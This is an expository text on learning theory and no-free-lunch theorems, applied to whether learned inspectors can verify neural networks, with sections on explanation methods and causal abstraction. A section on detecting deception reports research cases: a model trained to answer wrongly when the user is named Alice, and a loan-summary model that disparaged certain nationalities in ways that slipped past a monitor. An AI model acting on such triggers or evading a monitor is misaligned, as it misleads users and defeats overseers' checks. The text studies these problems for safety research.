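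The class $H$ is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if there is a rule such that, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the rule's error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when it has at least $m(\epsilon, \delta)$ examples. The same number $m(\epsilon, \delta)$ has to work for every distribution on which some classifier in $H$ makes no errors.

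A simple case is the class of cutoffs on the number line, which give label 1 to every number below some value and 0 to the rest. The rule picks any cutoff that agrees with all the examples. Its error can exceed $\epsilon$ only if no example falls in a zone of probability $\epsilon$ on one side of the true cutoff. With $n$ examples, the chance that this happens on either side is at most $2e^{-\epsilon n}$, so $\log(2/\delta)/\epsilon$ examples are enough to keep the error within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of at most 1% with 99% probability, 530 examples are enough, however the numbers are distributed.

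Whether a class is learnable depends on how many different labellings it can produce. A class *shatters* a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of the set. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff gives label 0 to the smaller of two numbers and 1 to the larger. Intervals, which give label 1 to the numbers between two endpoints, have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers but not the middle one. Rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides have a VC dimension of 4, because any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of a set of five also contains the remaining points. Convex regions in the plane have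 an infinite VC dimension, by the argument with points on a circle.

Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute for finding the VC dimension. The class of classifiers that output 1 when $\sin(\theta x) > 0$ has one parameter, $\theta$, but its VC dimension is infinite.

If $H$ shatters a set of $2n$ points, every labelling used in the no-free-lunch proof is available within $H$, so $n$ examples are not enough. A class with infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC learnable. Conversely, every class with a finite VC dimension $d$ is PAC learnable. On $m$ points, with $m > d + 1$, it can produce at most $(em/d)^d$ labellings. For $d = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$ this is about $2 \times 10^{24}$, out of roughly $10^{301}$ conceivable labellings. With so few to choose from, a classifier that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck. The necessary number of examples satisfies

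$$C_1\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \;\leq\; m(\epsilon, \delta) \;\leq\; C_2\,\frac{d\log(1/\epsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that do not depend on the class.

The classes that escape the no-free-lunch theorem in this sense are therefore exactly those with a finite VC dimension. With enough examples, a learner can get close to the lowest error in such a class, but that error may be far above the Bayes error. A finite VC dimension can also be too large for learning to be practical. The class of all labellings of 100 million points has a VC dimension of 100 million. It is formally PAC learnable, but with a million examples, any learning rule has an average error of at least about 0.495 on some labelling.

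### Three possible speeds

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, studied a requirement between PAC learnability and universal consistency. A class $H$ is learnable at rate $R$ if some rule satisfies

$$\mathbf{E}L_n \leq C\,R(cn) \quad \text{for all } n$$

on every distribution for which $H$ contains classifiers with errors as close to zero as we like. The form of $R$ is the same for all these distributions, but the constants $C$ and $c$ may depend on the distribution.

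Bousquet and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, the best possible rate for any class with at least three classifiers is exponential ($e^{-n}$), linear ($1/n$), or arbitrarily slow. In the arbitrarily slow case, no rate holds for every distribution.

Any finite class $H$ has an exponential rate. On a given distribution, let $\epsilon$ be the smallest error among the imperfect classifiers in $H$. Each of these fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1 - \epsilon)^n$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $|H|(1 - \epsilon)^n$. Cutoffs on the number line have a linear rate. The class of all classifiers requires arbitrarily slow rates, as Theorem 7.2 shows.

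A class can have infinite VC dimension and still be learnable at an exponential rate. In one example from *A Theory of Universal Learning*, the observations come in disjoint blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points. Each classifier gives label 1 to some points in a single block and 0 to everything else. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. But a learning rule can predict 0 everywhere until it receives an example with label 1. That example identifies the block, which leaves only finitely many classifiers. PAC learning fails because the choice of block may depend on $n$, and some block is always too large for $n$ examples. The exponential rate is for a fixed distribution, so the size of the block stays the same as $n$ grows.

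Bousquet and colleagues distinguish the three groups with a questioning game. A questioner names a point, hears a label, names another point that may depend on the answer, and so on. The questioner must choose points so that every possible sequence of answers, however long, agrees with some classifier in $H$. If no questioner can do this forever, the rate is exponential. With cutoffs on the number line, the questioner can go on forever, because there is always another number between the last point labelled 1 and the last point labelled 0. With cutoffs on the whole numbers, the questioner eventually has to stop, because that gap contains only finitely many numbers. In a harder version of the game, the questioner names one point in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, and every combination of labels must remain possible. The rate is arbitrarily slow if the questioner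 can go on forever in the harder game, and linear if that is possible only in the easier one.

These are the rates of the best rule for each class, and common rules can be slower. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing any classifier in $H$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied ERM when it makes the worst choice among the classifiers that fit. They found four possible rates for the classes ERM can learn: exponential, $1/n$, $(\log n)/n$ and arbitrarily slow. The rate is exponential only for finite classes and arbitrarily slow exactly when the VC dimension is infinite. For example, cutoffs on the whole numbers have an exponential rate under the best rule but a $1/n$ rate under ERM.

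The table lists the order of choices in each result.

| Result | Fixed first | Chosen afterwards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal consistency (Stone) | A suitable rule | Any distribution; then $n$ grows | Error tends to the Bayes error |
| Theorem 7.1 | Any rule, and $n$ | A bad distribution | Error near 1/2, Bayes error zero |
| Theorem 7.2 | Any rule, and a sequence $a_n \to 0$ | One bad distribution for all $n$ | Error at least $a_n$ at every $n$ |
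| Averaging theorem (Schaffer, Wolpert) | Any rule, $n$, and how observations are distributed | Nothing: average over all labellings | Off-training-set error exactly 1/2 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Any rule, and $n$ | A bad distribution | Error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 |
| PAC learnability | A class, a suitable rule, $\epsilon$, $\delta$, and then $n$ | Any distribution that the class fits | Error at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ |
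| Universal rates (Bousquet and colleagues) | A class, a suitable rule, and a rate $R$ | Any distribution that the class fits; then $C$ and $c$ | Error at most $C\,R(cn)$ at every $n$ |

### What does the averaging theorem mean?

Wolpert concluded in the 1990s that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Critics replied that the average gives every labelling the same weight, and that this amounts to assuming a world where learning is impossible. If all labellings are equally likely, the next unseen label is a fifty-fifty guess no matter how many examples came before, so all methods do equally badly.

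In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) argues that the theorems do not assume that all labellings are equally likely in the real world. The equal weights are a tool for comparing methods. Wolpert considers another result more important, which concerns *priors*, or probability distributions over labellings. When all priors are weighted equally, if method A beats method B on some priors, B beats A by a corresponding amount on the others. The fact that real labellings are not random is therefore not enough by itself to justify preferring A. One also has to say what regularity they have and show that A suits it.

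Sterkenburg and Grünwald, responding to Wolpert's earlier versions of this argument, object that equal weights on priors need a justification just as much as equal weights on labellings do. They also see no reason to suppose that some probability distribution generates learning problems. In their view, Wolpert has to defend the weighting before anyone needs to refute the claim that all methods are equivalent.

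The objection is sound, but it gives little support to the idea of an all-purpose method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves accept a weaker statement that needs no weighting: for every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. Theorem 7.1 and the version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David both prove this for a fixed sample size.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own proposal is to stop treating every learning method as a function of the data alone. ERM, for instance, takes two inputs, the examples and a class $H$ that expresses the user's assumptions. For a finite class, they show that its expected error exceeds the lowest error in $H$ by at most

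$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |H|}{2n}},$$

whatever the distribution. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.026. A perverse method that picks the classifier with the most mistakes on the examples comes equally close to the highest error in $H$. So there is a good reason to prefer ERM to its opposite, given the same class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a *model-relative* justification, where the model is the class $H$.

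This is consistent with the averaging theorem, which gives ERM and its opposite the same average, because under the equal weighting the classifiers in $H$ almost always have nearly the same error. If we fix a million classifiers and then label a very large set of observations by coin tosses, all of them will typically have an error close to one half, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. ERM has a real advantage only when some classifier in $H$ does clearly better than the worst one.

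A model-relative justification does not show that the class suits the problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no class has an absolute justification, because every class is a bad choice in some learning situations. The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests. Sterkenburg and Grünwald want a reason to believe that the class suits the problem, much as Wolpert wants one for the method. Some researchers look for that reason in the simplicity of the labellings that occur in practice.

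Other guarantees are relative too. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends *meta-induction*, which combines several prediction methods and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. In the long run, suitable versions do nearly as well as the best available method on any sequence of events, though this helps little if all the available methods are bad. Wolpert accepts that such "free lunches" exist, because the averaging theorem only compares methods in isolation, whereas meta-induction exploits how their errors are related. He also claims that Schurz favours a particular prior, but Schurz denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023).

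The model-relative defence is least convincing for neural networks, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. The natural choice for $H$ is the set of all networks with a given structure, but large networks can represent practically any continuous function, so a guarantee based on the size of the class is nearly empty. Many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly but can give very different answers on new cases. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights and have short descriptions. The assumption that needs defending therefore lies partly in the training procedure, and no one has written it down as a class of classifiers.

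## Does the theorem apply to inspecting networks?

It applies to an inspector that has to work out the specification from labelled networks and nothing else. It does not apply to an inspector that starts with the specification and can check it. Most of the inspectors people want fall somewhere in between, so it helps to take the argument from no free lunch to "no reliable inspector" one premise at a time:

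1. There are far more possible networks than labelled examples.
2. The correct labels could follow any pattern.
3. The inspector knows the specification only through labelled examples.
4. A reliable inspector is one with a guarantee for every population of networks.

If all four premises hold, no inspector is reliable. For any inspector, the proof of Theorem 7.1 constructs a population and a labelling on which the inspector's error is close to one half.

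### Are there too many networks?

Premise 1 is true even of the toy networks, as the memorising inspector showed. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights is one of about $10^{4.8\text{ billion}}$ possible networks, so nobody will ever label a noticeable share of them.

The count does depend on what the inspector compares. As the input runs from 0 to 255, the sum inside a toy network changes slope at most three times, once for each hidden unit. The output can therefore switch between 0 and 1 at most four times, which leaves at most

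$$2\left[\binom{255}{0} + \binom{255}{1} + \binom{255}{2} + \binom{255}{3} + \binom{255}{4}\right] \approx 350 \text{ million}$$

different behaviours for all $2^{80}$ networks. An inspector that runs each network on all 256 inputs and memorises the outputs has far fewer cases to learn than one that memorises weights. This shortcut works only for behavioural specifications with few possible inputs.

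### Could the labels follow any pattern?

A fixed, well-defined specification determines every network's label, so premise 2 is false. There are $2^{2^{80}}$ ways to label the toy networks, and only one of them matches the specification "never outputs 1 on an input above 200". The proof of Theorem 7.1 depends on searching all possible lists of labels for one on which the learner does badly. Once the specification is fixed, there is only one list, and a rule that answers according to it makes no mistakes on any population.

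This helps little when the right list is unknown. In the toy networks with $w_1 = 1$, $b_1 = -128$, $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = v_3 = 0$, the weights $w_2$, $b_2$, $w_3$ and $b_3$ have no effect on the output. These weights can take $2^{32}$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. For each combination, the network with $c = -126$ violates the specification and the one with $c = -127$ satisfies it. We can build a population by tossing a coin for each combination to decide which of these two networks to include.

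The specification has not changed, but the labels are as random across the 4.3 billion combinations as the coin tosses. An inspector that uses only $c$ is always right, while one that ignores $c$ can only guess about combinations it hasn't seen, and a million examples leave more than 99.9% of them unseen. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule uses $c$ but is still wrong about 48% of the time. With a million examples, the closest one is typically about five steps away in the idle weights, so a difference of one step in $c$ hardly affects which example is closest.

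Someone who cannot change the specification can therefore still make the labels look arbitrary to a learner by choosing the population. The inspector that looks at $c$ avoids this problem because it uses knowledge of how the specification depends on the weights.

### Does the inspector know the specification?

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3. An inspector that has the toy specification from the start can run a network on the 55 relevant inputs, so it is right on every population without any examples. The no-free-lunch theorems do not cover this inspector, because they concern only procedures that draw conclusions from data alone. A stated specification acts as a second input, like the class $H$ that Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose, but with only one member.

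There is also a lot of room between knowing the specification exactly and knowing nothing about it. Suppose the inspector starts with $N$ candidate specifications, one of which is correct, and picks any candidate that fits all $n$ examples. By the same reasoning as for finite classes of classifiers,

$$n \geq \frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples are enough to keep the error within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every population. The table applies this to the toy networks, for an error of at most 1% with 99% probability.

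| What the inspector knows in advance | Candidates | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The exact condition | 1 | 0 |
| "Never outputs 1 above a limit", but not the limit | 256 | about 1,000 |
| "Never outputs 1 on certain inputs", but not which inputs | $2^{256}$ | about 18,200 |
| Only that the condition is behavioural | at most $2^{350\text{ million}}$ | about 24 billion |
| Nothing | $2^{2^{80}}$ | about $8 \times 10^{25}$ |

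An inspector can avoid false passes if it is given the form of the condition, even without being given the forbidden inputs. It starts with a list of all 256 inputs and treats every input on the list as forbidden. Whenever a network labelled "matches" outputs 1 on an input, the inspector removes that input from the list. It passes a new network only if the network outputs 0 on every input still on the list. If the labels are correct, the truly forbidden inputs are never removed, so the inspector's only mistakes are false alarms.

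A learner with no prior knowledge can fit any labels, and *Understanding Machine Learning* says of such learners, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Without prior knowledge, the number of examples sufficient for learning is larger than the number of networks.

But a learned inspector is least useful in the favourable cases, where someone can state the condition and compute the verdict. Learning can then at most make the check faster. People mostly want learned inspectors for conditions such as "deceptive" or "safe", which nobody knows how to compute from a network's weights.

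### Learning "deceptive" from examples

A small puzzle shows what goes wrong when examples are all there is. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Suppose that $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$. What is $f(0)$? The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which gives 0. But the function

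$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

fits the three examples equally well and gives 9. In total, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and each of the 19 possible answers for $f(0)$ has the same number of functions behind it. Choosing a small class of functions doesn't settle the matter either. The 361 straight lines include the obvious guess, but an equally small class of cubics includes its rival. Whatever makes us prefer the line, it isn't in the examples.

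With deception, both the unwanted rule and the wanted one may look reasonable. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a detector, because it is so hard to label a model confidently as deceptive or honest.

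One of their cases is a model that developers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This is more likely to be a conditioned response, without any view about what Alice will believe, than deception. Another is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then decides on the loan. The training data rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. Smith and colleagues lean towards thinking that it had acquired a habit rather than that it was planning to get information past the monitor, but they say that one would have to investigate.

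Suppose an inspector learns from many networks like the one with the Alice trigger, all labelled "deceptive", and many ordinary networks labelled "honest". The rules "contains a trigger for false answers" and "tries to create false beliefs" both fit every example, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish between them. But they disagree about a network that schemes without any fixed trigger, which is the case that matters most in a safety audit.

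Smith and colleagues discuss several ways round the problem. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. In the terms of the table, this shortens the list of candidates by saying more about the condition in advance. It still requires knowing what a model believes, and they show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs rather than make it lie. Another is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complicated ones. They note that this has often succeeded elsewhere in machine learning. It might succeed here too, and the no-free-lunch theorem only means that the examples alone can't guarantee it.

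### Does reliability require a guarantee for every population?

A guarantee for the networks that developers actually train would be enough for an auditor. It need not cover every conceivable population, because nobody will submit networks chosen by 4.3 billion coin tosses. Premise 4 is therefore stronger than practice requires.

A weaker guarantee, however, requires specifying which populations it covers. Devroye and colleagues conclude from their theorems that no classifier is guaranteed to be close to the Bayes error unless the distribution belongs to a known, restricted class. Restricting which observations can occur is not enough, because their labels could still vary wildly. An auditor might know exactly which networks will arrive next year but not how their weights relate to the label "deceptive". The auditor also can't rely on the examples to confirm an assumption about that relation.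 Devroye and colleagues point out that data alone can't reveal, for instance, whether $\eta$ is smooth.

The assumption has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the developers trained the networks. It need not be the same for every inspector. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recall an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of confusing two claims about reasoning from past cases to new ones. Every such inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. An inspector for one company's chatbots and an inspector for image classifiers can each rely on a modest assumption about their own population, without any assumption about networks in general.

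The demand that an inspector work for every population can also be met, and becomes impossible only when combined with ignorance of the specification. An inspector that can compute the specification meets the demand without examples. The inspector that learns an unknown list of forbidden inputs meets it with 18,200 examples, provided that they come from the same population as the networks it will judge.

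### What if the inspector has to handle every specification?

A defender of the original argument may reply that an all-purpose inspector can't be built around one condition, because auditors will keep thinking of new ones, and that across all of them the labels do follow every pattern. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the inspector receives each specification.

Suppose first that the specification is part of the input. In the toy case, an auditor can describe a set of forbidden inputs with a string of 256 bits, one per input. The inspector takes a network and a string, runs the network on all 256 inputs, and returns "matches" if the network never outputs 1 on a forbidden input. There are $2^{80} \times 2^{256} = 2^{336}$ possible pairs, but there is only one function to compute, and this short procedure computes it correctly for every pair.

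It could not do the same for every labelling of the toy networks, because most labellings have no description much shorter than a complete list of verdicts, which takes $2^{80}$ bits, or about 150 billion terabytes. No auditor could supply such a list, so the specifications that anyone will ever state are a tiny minority of the $2^{2^{80}}$ possible labellings.

The theorem applies in full if the inspector instead receives each specification only as a set of labelled networks, and the specification could be anything. After a billion labelled examples, $2^{2^{80} - 10^9}$ labellings of the toy networks still fit the examples, and exactly half of them label any particular unseen network "matches".

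Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to an inspector that tries to learn from experience what specifications tend to look like. Even if it has been given the correct verdicts on all $2^{80}$ networks for each of a thousand earlier specifications, every labelling is still possible for the next one, and each is compatible with equally many ways of continuing the series. The researchers use a population of creatures to illustrate that selection can favour a useful tendency only if it was already over-represented. Each creature is born with a fixed function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Every day a number $x$ comes up, and only the creatures whose function returns $x$ for the input $x$ survive. After three different numbers, all the survivors have given three correct answers, but if every function was equally common at the start,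 only one in 19 of them survives a new number on the fourth day.

In practice, the specifications people write probably resemble one another, so experience with some should help with others. This is a further assumption, and it can fail. Suppose an inspector reads a written specification but has to learn from examples how to apply it. Developers could train it on billions of toy networks and forbidden sets, because a computer can produce all the correct verdicts. Those verdicts depend only on behaviour, so the inspector might well learn to treat networks with identical outputs as equivalent. Suppose an auditor then specifies that no hidden unit may be active on inputs above 200. As before, the all-zero network satisfies this mechanistic condition and the network with $c = -127$ violates it, so an inspector that treats the two as equivalent must get one wrong.

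### No-free-lunch theorems about explanations

Researchers have proved impossibility results about methods for interpreting networks, and one of these is called a no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns *post hoc explanations*, which describe how a trained network responds near one input. Typically, the method replaces the network with a simple function, such as a weighted sum of the input features, and treats the weights as a measure of how much each feature matters.

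Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple function to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the misfit. Let $f$ be the network, $G$ the class of simple functions and $\ell$ the measure of misfit. The distance between the network and the class is

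$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\, \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x),$$

the worst misfit of the best simple function. The theorem is that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst misfit is at least $d(f, G)$. The proof is short. Every function in $G$, including the chosen explanation, has a misfit of at least $d(f, G)$ at some input, and one can pick a neighbourhood that contains this input.

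For example, one hidden unit in the toy network computes $\max(0, x - 128)$. Near $x = 50$, the straight line $g(x) = 0$ explains the unit perfectly, and it does so up to $x = 128$, but at $x = 255$ it is off by 127. Another line would do better overall, but every line is off by at least about 32 at some input, so $d(f, G)$ is about 32.

Han and colleagues also tested the idea on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They used each explanation to find the least important features, then altered those features and measured how much the prediction changed. If the explanation is good, the change should be small. When they set the features to zero, five methods did best, including the widely used LIME and Integrated Gradients. When they added random noise instead, two others, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients, did best.

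None of this implies that an inspector must fail. The theorem concerns a single network and varies the inputs, whereas a claim about inspectors concerns a population of networks. The obstacle in the theorem is that a simple function can't reproduce a complicated one. More data would not help, because the theorem involves no labelled examples, but the obstacle disappears when the network itself belongs to $G$, since $d(f, G)$ is then zero. An inspector also only has to give one correct verdict, not reproduce the network's outputs, and this may be possible even when no simple function resembles the network.

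*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to inspection because it concerns conclusions that people draw about a model's behaviour. It covers methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores for the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. For reasonably rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

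The toy networks show how this can happen. The network with $c = -126$ outputs 1 only at $x = 255$. A second network differs only in having $v_1 = 0$, so it never outputs 1. Before the final comparison with zero, both networks have the value −126 at $x = 0$ and at $x = 100$. Any complete method with 0 as the baseline must therefore give the input a score of zero at $x = 100$ in both networks. An inspector given only this score cannot distinguish the violating network from the satisfying one. The score leaves out information that the full weights contain, so an inspector given the weights doesn't have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once the question is concrete, running the model many times can work better than many elaborate attribution methods.

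### Do such results matter in practice?

In online debates about interpretability, some researchers set aside results like no free lunch because impossibility theorems sometimes make no difference in practice. The forum post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that a network's weights could in principle hide deception from any inspection, a worry that one commenter connected with no free lunch. But the post supports the researchers' view by distinguishing what weights could contain from what training tends to put there. Similarly, no method can prove the interesting properties of every possible program, but engineers do prove such properties of programs that people have written and use.

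This view drops one of the four premises, the demand to cover every population, and covers only trained networks. That is legitimate, but whether trained networks are regular enough is an empirical question, and the post describes its optimistic scenarios as plausible rather than probable.

Sceptics have replied that this tests interpretability only on the easy cases. A method that detects the few kinds of misbehaviour researchers already have in mind may miss other ways an advanced system could cause a catastrophe. This objection applies to an inspector for "safe", but not to an inspector for one stated condition, such as a limit on payments. Nobody has a complete list of what an inspector for "safe" should look for, and examples of known failures don't determine the verdict on unknown ones.

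The sceptics add that some dangers arise from the interaction between a system and its surroundings, so inspecting its internals alone cannot reveal them. If that is right, the difficulty goes beyond the no-free-lunch theorem. The toy network with $c = -126$ does no harm where the input 255 never occurs. Suppose that 255 occurs in half of the places where people run copies of the network, and that the specification is "causes no harm where it runs". The copies have identical weights but different labels, so an inspector given only the weights will be wrong about half of them, however many examples it has.

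## Does "matches the specification" always have one answer?

There is always one answer for a behavioural specification, because the network's outputs on the relevant inputs determine whether it matches, even if there are too many to compute. For a mechanistic specification, the answer depends on what it means for a network to carry out a procedure, and researchers disagree about how to define that. Even when there is one correct label, the people labelling the training examples can get it wrong, and some kinds of error do not average out over many examples.

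### Testing whether a network follows a procedure

The most developed definition comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents as a foundation for finding understandable algorithms inside networks. The specification is an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and a map translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. To test the map, a researcher changes an internal value in the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compares their outputs. The network implements the algorithm if the outputs match for every such change.

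This example is simplified from one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The input is four numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, each 0 or 1. The answer is "same" if the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$ both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal numbers, and "different" otherwise. The algorithm sets $B_1 = 1$ if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 if not, sets $B_2$ in the same way from $x_3$ and $x_4$, and answers "same" if $B_1 = B_2$ and "different" if not.

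Consider a network with the hidden units

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

It then computes $|(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$ and answers "same" if the result is zero. The proposed map reads $B_1 = 1$ when $h_1 = h_2$, and $B_2 = 1$ when $h_3 = h_4$. One test of this map goes as follows:

1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the algorithm has $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. The hidden units are (0, 0, 0, 1). Both answer "different".
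2. On a second input, (1, 0, 0, 0), the algorithm has $B_1 = 0$, and the network has $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$.
3. Return to the first input, but give $B_1$ its value from the second. Now $B_1 = B_2 = 0$, so the algorithm answers "same".
4. Make the same swap in the network. The hidden units become (1, 0, 0, 1), the final value is $|1 - 1| = 0$, and the network also answers "same".

Every other swap gives agreement too, because $h_1 + h_2$ always equals $1 - B_1$ and $h_3 + h_4$ always equals $1 - B_2$.

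A second network gives the same 16 answers from a memorised table. It has one hidden unit for each of the eight inputs whose answer is "different", and each unit is active only on its own input. For example, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + x_4 - x_3 - 2)$ is active only on (1, 1, 0, 1). The network answers "different" if any unit is active. All eight units are zero on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), but $B_1$ is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. No map can recover $B_1$ from these units, so the table network does not implement the algorithm. Causal abstraction can therefore distinguish two networks that no behavioural specification could.

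### Many explanations for one network

A network can also implement several algorithms at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied small networks whose candidate explanations they could list. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different combinations of simpler logical operations compute this function, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

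The researchers first removed units and connections from the network in every possible combination and found 85 remaining parts, or *circuits*, that still gave perfect answers. They then worked out which logical operations each circuit's units could be performing, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect mappings, including at least one for each algorithm.

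As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four operations.

Despite these numbers, the question "does this network implement algorithm A?" still has a definite answer, which is yes if at least one mapping passes, even if 100 do. The problem arises when a specification assumes that a network has only one algorithm, as in "uses A rather than B" or "does not rely on B". If mappings for both A and B pass every test, the tests give no reason to say that the network uses one rather than the other. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but that did not leave just one in their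 experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

The problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The results also depended on the test used, as setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

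### What if the map can be anything?

So far each variable has had its own group of units, but this is rare in trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that researchers trained on a version of the equality task. The researchers could not find separate groups of units for $B_1$ and $B_2$, but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations, which means looking at weighted sums of units instead of single units. A usable definition therefore has to let the map recombine units, and someone has to decide how much recombination to allow.

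In another example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a circuit computes $D_1$, which is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$. It separately computes the final answer, $D_2$ (1 for "same"), directly from all four inputs and outputs it. Nothing in the circuit checks whether the second pair is equal, and $D_1$ has no effect on the output. But suppose the map takes $B_1$ from $D_1$ and sets $B_2$ to 1 when $D_1 = D_2$. These values are always correct, and the swaps also work if we change $D_2$ along with $D_1$. On (1, 1, 0, 1), for instance, $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$. To set $B_1$ to 0 and keep $B_2$ at 0, we set $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, and the output becomes "same", as the algorithm requires. Many people would say that this circuit does not follow the two-step algorithm, but it matches under a definition that allows such recombinations.

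If there is no limit on the map from a network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, almost every network counts as matching the specification. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that in every layer some internal state leads to each possible output. The map can then recover the input from the internal state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. When a test changes one of those variables, running the map in reverse gives an internal state that makes the network produce the required output.

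The theorem does not apply to the table network because several inputs leave all its hidden units at zero. Adding four hidden units that copy the inputs and have no outgoing connections changes the label from "does not match" to "matches", even though the network still looks up its answer in a table. The label changes because an unrestricted map can now read the input from the added units, compute $B_1$ and $B_2$ from it, and switch table units on or off to produce whatever answer a swap requires.

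Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the right next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers trained flexible, non-linear maps and measured how often the network's output after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. Agreement reached 100% on models whose weights were still random, which cannot do the task, so the algorithm was evidently in the map.

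Learning has limits that don't apply to the theorem. On a version of the equality task, agreement on new examples never rose much above 50% for one of three algorithms, even though the map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly.

### Restrict the map, test it on new inputs, or accept several answers

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations or other linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to full agreement only on the fully trained model. But networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Linear maps can also match too much. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Parasite Features* when they looked for the carrying of digits, the earlier example of a mechanistic specification.

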